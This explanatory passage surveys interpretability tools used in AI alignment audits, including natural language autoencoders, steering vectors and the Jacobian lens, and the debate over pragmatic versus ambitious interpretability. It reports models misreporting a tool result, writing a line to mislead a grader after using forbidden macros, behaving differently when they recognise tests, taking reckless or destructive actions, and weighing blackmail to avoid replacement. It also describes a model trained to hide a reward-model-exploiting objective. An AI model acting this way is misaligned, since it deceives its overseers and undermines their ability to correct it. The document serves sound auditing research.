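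*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a case from this audit that used an attribution graph. Automated tests had shown that Opus 4.6 sometimes ignored a tool's output when it was wrong or surprising. In one test, a user asked the model to run code to solve an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus 4.6 answered 491 and didn't mention the conflict, despite instructions to report results accurately.

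The answer was right, but the model had misreported what the tool returned, and the transcript doesn't show whether it had planned to. In the attribution graph, features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model was still reading the problem, so it had worked out the answer before it ran the tool. When it wrote its reply, it attended to both its own answer and the tool's, but more strongly to its own. The researchers also used a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which describes a model's internal state in words. Its descriptions mentioned deception only at the token where the model misreported the answer. The researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy but hadn't planned to deceive. Of the paper's four main case studies, this is the only one that used an attribution graph.

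Steering vectors, a cruder method, had a bigger effect on the 2025 audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had a misalignment rate of 0% in Anthropic's alignment tests, but it had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action when it recognised one. Anthropic's researchers compared the model's internal activity on two contrasting prompts to find a steering vector, a direction in that activity that represented awareness of being tested. When they subtracted the vector during the tests, the misalignment rate rose to about 8%.

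*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) points out that, despite years of work on dictionaries, SAE features did no better than this vector from a single pair of prompts. The true rate could be higher than 8% because steering removed only part of the awareness, or lower because steering can have side effects that look like misalignment.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* system card, which also covers Mythos 5, again cites interpretability analyses when discussing the reckless or destructive actions that Mythos 5 sometimes took in pursuit of a user's goals.

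### Auditing a model with a hidden objective

An auditor of a real model can't check the findings against a known answer, so researchers compare methods on a "model organism", a model with a flaw they put there themselves. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic built a well-known one, the model that recommended chocolate for soup, for a blind auditing game in 2025.

The researchers trained Claude 3.5 Haiku in two stages. In the first stage, the training text included synthetic documents about an invented University of Oxford paper, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share. One was a harmless taste for chocolate, but another was an aversion to telling people to see a doctor. The second stage taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal this.

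Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three found it, using SAE features, searches of the training data and attempts to provoke revealing behaviour. Like most outside testers, the fourth team could only converse with the model and didn't find the objective.

That is a good argument for giving auditors more access, but it doesn't separate the value of a model's internals from the value of its training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that earlier successes at this task depended crucially on having the data. Bricken and colleagues' AI agents could succeed at the task with an SAE trained on the model's own training data, but failed with one trained on a corpus without the synthetic documents. The SAE may therefore have worked mainly as a complicated way to search the training data for incriminating passages. That wouldn't help if the auditor had no access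 to the data, or if the model had learned its goal from many documents that never state it.

### Turning a model's state into words

NLAs don't need a dictionary or a list of known concepts. An NLA consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The first, the activation verbalizer, receives the model's internal activity at one token and one layer and writes a description of it. The second, the activation reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activity. The quality of the reconstruction is the fraction of variance explained:

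$$\text{FVE}=1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-R(z)\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}$$

Here $h$ is the real activity, $z$ is the description, $R(z)$ is the reconstruction and $\bar h$ is the average activity. An FVE of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than guessing the average every time, and an FVE of 1 means it is perfect.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, and the verbalizer by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that allow a better reconstruction. In early experiments that began with this training, some runs collapsed into garbled text even as the FVE rose. The researchers therefore first train both models on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of ordinary text, which gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning then raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*, a shorter account for general readers,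 adds that the descriptions become more informative during this stage.

This process doesn't reward descriptions for being true or even readable, so the two models could in principle end up using a private code. To check for one, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse after each change, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

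Another experiment tested whether the descriptions identify something the model uses. The instructions to Opus 4.6 contained a line of code that rewarded even numbers, and a user asked for an odd number. The model almost always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward. The researchers took the NLA's description at the end of that line, changed "rewarded" to "penalised", and had the reconstructor turn both versions into activity. When they added the difference to the model's real activity at that token, the model gave odd numbers much more often.

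The edit changed only how the description referred to the reward, so it didn't directly promote odd numbers. It is therefore better evidence than an experiment in which the researchers changed a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse", since "mouse" was in the edited text. The rhyme edit also worked only about half the time. The reward experiment is fragile too, and the researchers couldn't reproduce the model's original behaviour through Anthropic's public interface.

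### What NLAs found in real audits

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. One user who mentioned vodka got a reply in Russian. The word "vodka" did not seem to cause the switch, because the NLA's descriptions referred to Russian before the word appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". In five such transcripts, each with a different language, the descriptions referred to the language of the reply well before the model wrote in it.

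This suggested a fault in the training data. Perhaps someone had translated foreign prompts into English but left the responses in the original language, which would teach a model to guess a user's "real" language from slight cues. The researchers later found training examples that matched this description. This is one of the more convincing cases because other people can inspect those examples without trusting the NLA.

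In the audit of Claude Mythos Preview, the model had to complete a task without using macros (saved sequences of commands). It used one anyway and wrote a line in its script stating that it hadn't. In the NLA's descriptions, the line was a way to mislead a grader. The model's written output contained no such reasoning.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied evaluation awareness in Opus 4.6 more systematically. They ran the NLA on 50 random tokens from each response and flagged the transcript if any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. This flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those 10 the model never wrote that it suspected it was being tested. For comparison, they ran the NLA on 50 of Anthropic's own coding sessions. It flagged two, both conversations about designing evaluations.

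A model's beliefs aren't observable, so the researchers checked whether the rate changed as expected. They had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to sound more like real use, and the rate fell or stayed the same on all of them, though some of the differences were small enough to be noise. Steering the model towards or away from evaluation awareness also moved the rate in the expected direction. The method can therefore compare two tests or two versions of a prompt, but a rate of 20% doesn't mean the model believes it is being tested 20% of the time.

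The NLA did worse on a scenario in which the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. The model's own responses revealed awareness more often than the NLA did. These responses ran to thousands of tokens, and only a small part of them expressed suspicion. If awareness showed up on 1% of tokens, a random sample of 50 would have about a 40% chance of including at least one of them. But a larger sample might not have helped, because even the descriptions of tokens next to the stated suspicion didn't mention it.

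### Comparing tools on the same audit

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested NLAs on the model with the hidden objective. The auditors were AI agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which the researchers chose because it couldn't answer from knowledge of the original auditing game. An agent succeeded if it established that the model knew its odd behaviour exploited documented biases in reward models. The researchers varied which tools and training data each agent had. They trained both the NLA and the SAE on generic text, without the synthetic documents.

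| Training data the agent could search | Effect of adding an NLA | Effect of adding an SAE |
|---|---|---|
| None | Agents could find the root cause | No reliable improvement |
| First-stage data only | No benefit, since search worked well alone | No reliable improvement |
| All stages | Higher success rate | No reliable improvement |

In a typical success without training data, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe and ran the NLA on the response. Some of the descriptions called the behaviour an example of known reward-model biases. The SAE had features for individual biases, such as one for chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them.

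Agents that could search only the data from the first stage of training did better than agents that could search all the training data. The agents with full access mostly searched the data from later stages, because they seemed to assume that misalignment comes from those stages. More access can evidently make an audit worse if it encourages the auditor to look in the wrong place.

The NLA had an advantage because it started as a copy of the model under audit and so inherited some knowledge of the synthetic documents. Its descriptions sometimes even named the Oxford study. An auditor with a real model's weights could use the same advantage, but only for things the model can put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a model with a hidden trigger, which the model may be unable to state even though other methods can detect it.

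The layer also mattered. The output of an NLA trained just before the middle of the model referred to reward models, while the output of NLAs trained two-thirds of the way through referred only to specific biases. The researchers knew to try the earlier layer because Lindsey and colleagues had already found a feature for reward-model bias near it. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model might have to train NLAs at several layers. The NLA mainly helped agents connect a behaviour to its cause, and did not help them find significantly more of the odd behaviours.

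Examining neurons can also reveal things that behavioural tests miss. Shone and Dunlap studied open models that developers had trained to "unlearn" hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the unlearning methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, even though the models did badly on tests of it. Changes in the neurons helped show how the knowledge was hidden.

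### Known errors and costs of NLAs

NLA descriptions contain many false statements. Given a text about Korean historical records, for instance, the NLA for Opus 4.6 named a chronicle the text didn't mention. False claims stayed about as common throughout training. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than names or quotations, and a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at several tokens. Deleting a true claim tended to hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims.

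All these checks concern claims about the text, which anyone can look up. An auditor cares more about claims such as "the model is trying to mislead the grader", which can't be checked against any text. The verbalizer is also a black box, and might infer from the activity something that the audited model never represented. Nor can it show how a model computes an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using NLAs to form hypotheses and more demanding methods to test them, as they did with 491 and 492.

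The reinforcement learning stage for Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, took 576 H100-hours (a day and a half on 16 H100s). Ameisen and colleagues estimated that a cross-layer transcoder for a Gemma model a third that size would take nearly seven times as many. The 576 hours exclude the first stage of training, though, and the researchers warn that the whole process may be prohibitively expensive for frontier models.

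Using an NLA is also slow, because it generates about 500 tokens for every token it describes. A transcript of 10,000 tokens, roughly the longest considered practical to cover in full, would need 5 million tokens of description. If each description is 375 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 250 hours to read them all. That is far less than the 30,000 hours it would take to read a graph for every token, and AI models can search and summarise the descriptions. But generating so much text rules out running an NLA on every token a model produces in a large training run. Simpler tools, such as SAEs or linear probes (small classifiers that look for one property in a model's activity), might need little enough computation for that.

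Anthropic has released its training code and NLAs for several open models, so outside auditors can use the method where they have the weights.

### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic introduced in 2026, costs much less per token. A Jacobian is a matrix that records how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. Here it describes how a small change in activity at one layer affects what the model goes on to compute. Researchers calculate it at many token positions and take the average:

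$$\bar J_\ell=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}J_{\ell,i}$$

$J_{\ell,i}$ is the Jacobian for layer $\ell$ at position $i$. Multiplying a token's activations at layer $\ell$ by the average Jacobian, $\bar J_\ell$, and converting the result into words gives a list that indicates which concepts the model is representing there. For a model as wide as Kimi K2, applying $\bar J_\ell$ takes about 51 million multiplications per layer, less than 0.2% of the number the model itself performs to process the token. Converting the result into words takes additional computation.

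Some positions give very noisy Jacobians, which spoil the average. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version called the J++ lens. It groups similar activity, fits one Jacobian to each group and combines the Jacobians using learned weights. In practice, the weights mostly discard the groups that give poor results. In their preliminary tests, the new lens more reliably found the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning, such as "Texas" for the Dallas prompt. An auditor would still need a circuit or an experiment to show that "Texas" led to "Austin".

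### Why two large teams changed course

Nanda and colleagues announced in December 2025 that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had moved away from trying to fully reverse-engineer neural networks. The team now picks problems that matter for safety and judges a method by whether it helps with a measurable task, such as extracting a hidden goal. It tries the simplest methods first, including prompting the model and reading its written reasoning.

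They were disappointed by progress on the ambitious approach, including in their own work. Dictionaries still had significant errors, which showed no sign of disappearing. Models also compensate when researchers switch a part off, as the backup heads in GPT-2 small do, which makes experimental results harder to interpret. The behaviour that matters most for safety now involves large models using tools over many steps, where most interpretability methods work poorly. Models designed to be readable had made some progress but seemed unlikely to become cheap enough for frontier use.

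Nanda and colleagues also think the field was measuring the wrong thing. They spent much of 2024 improving the trade-off between a dictionary's accuracy and its number of active features, without knowing how useful a given improvement was. They learned more from practical tests. For example, they expected classifiers built on SAE features to work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't. They still find SAEs useful for discovering things nobody thought to look for.

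Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar change a year later. Its main aim had been to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. Lindsey (2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*) writes that the team now focuses more on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

One reason is that a model's written reasoning may become less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Developers also have more real incidents to investigate, including cases in which AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. These investigations often centre on what the model was "thinking" at the time. Lindsey also wants to understand how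 training generalises, because efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

The two teams moved for partly different reasons. Nanda and colleagues put more weight on the shortcomings of reverse-engineering, while Lindsey mostly cites the growing demand for answers about current models.

### The case for full understanding

*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* describes the resulting debate as one between Nanda's pragmatic programme and an ambitious one that aims to understand networks completely, from the bottom up. Leo Gao, who worked on OpenAI's weight-sparse models, defends the ambitious programme. If Cammarata's claim that most neurons are already readable holds up, it would remove one of the obstacles that Nanda and colleagues list.

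In the discussion of the DeepMind post on the Alignment Forum, one commenter argued that important discoveries usually come from open-ended curiosity. The commenter said that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would be used, and might have achieved less if they had considered only plans likely to produce results within ten years. Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements, which can reduce the risks from AI substantially even if nobody solves the whole problem. Nanda and colleagues want some ambitious work to continue and call it one bet among several, but they think an additional researcher would probably achieve more elsewhere.

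*The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that if a method survives only when it beats simpler alternatives on some task, the field will keep whatever scores well, whether or not it helps anyone understand a model. The paper argues that NLAs fail because nobody can trace where a description came from and because the verbalizer may invent the thoughts that an auditor wants to monitor.

The second complaint is fair for a claim that rests on NLA descriptions alone. It is less persuasive for the replies in Russian, because the researchers used the descriptions to find faulty training data they could examine directly.

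The best argument for exhaustive audits is that they are meant to show that a model has no hidden problems, which partial understanding cannot do. Partial understanding was enough to expose misbehaviour in Sonnet 4.5 because the auditors already suspected that the model recognised its tests, but it could not have ruled out other problems. Even so, two teams that built some of the field's largest dictionaries are now putting less effort into making exhaustive audits possible.
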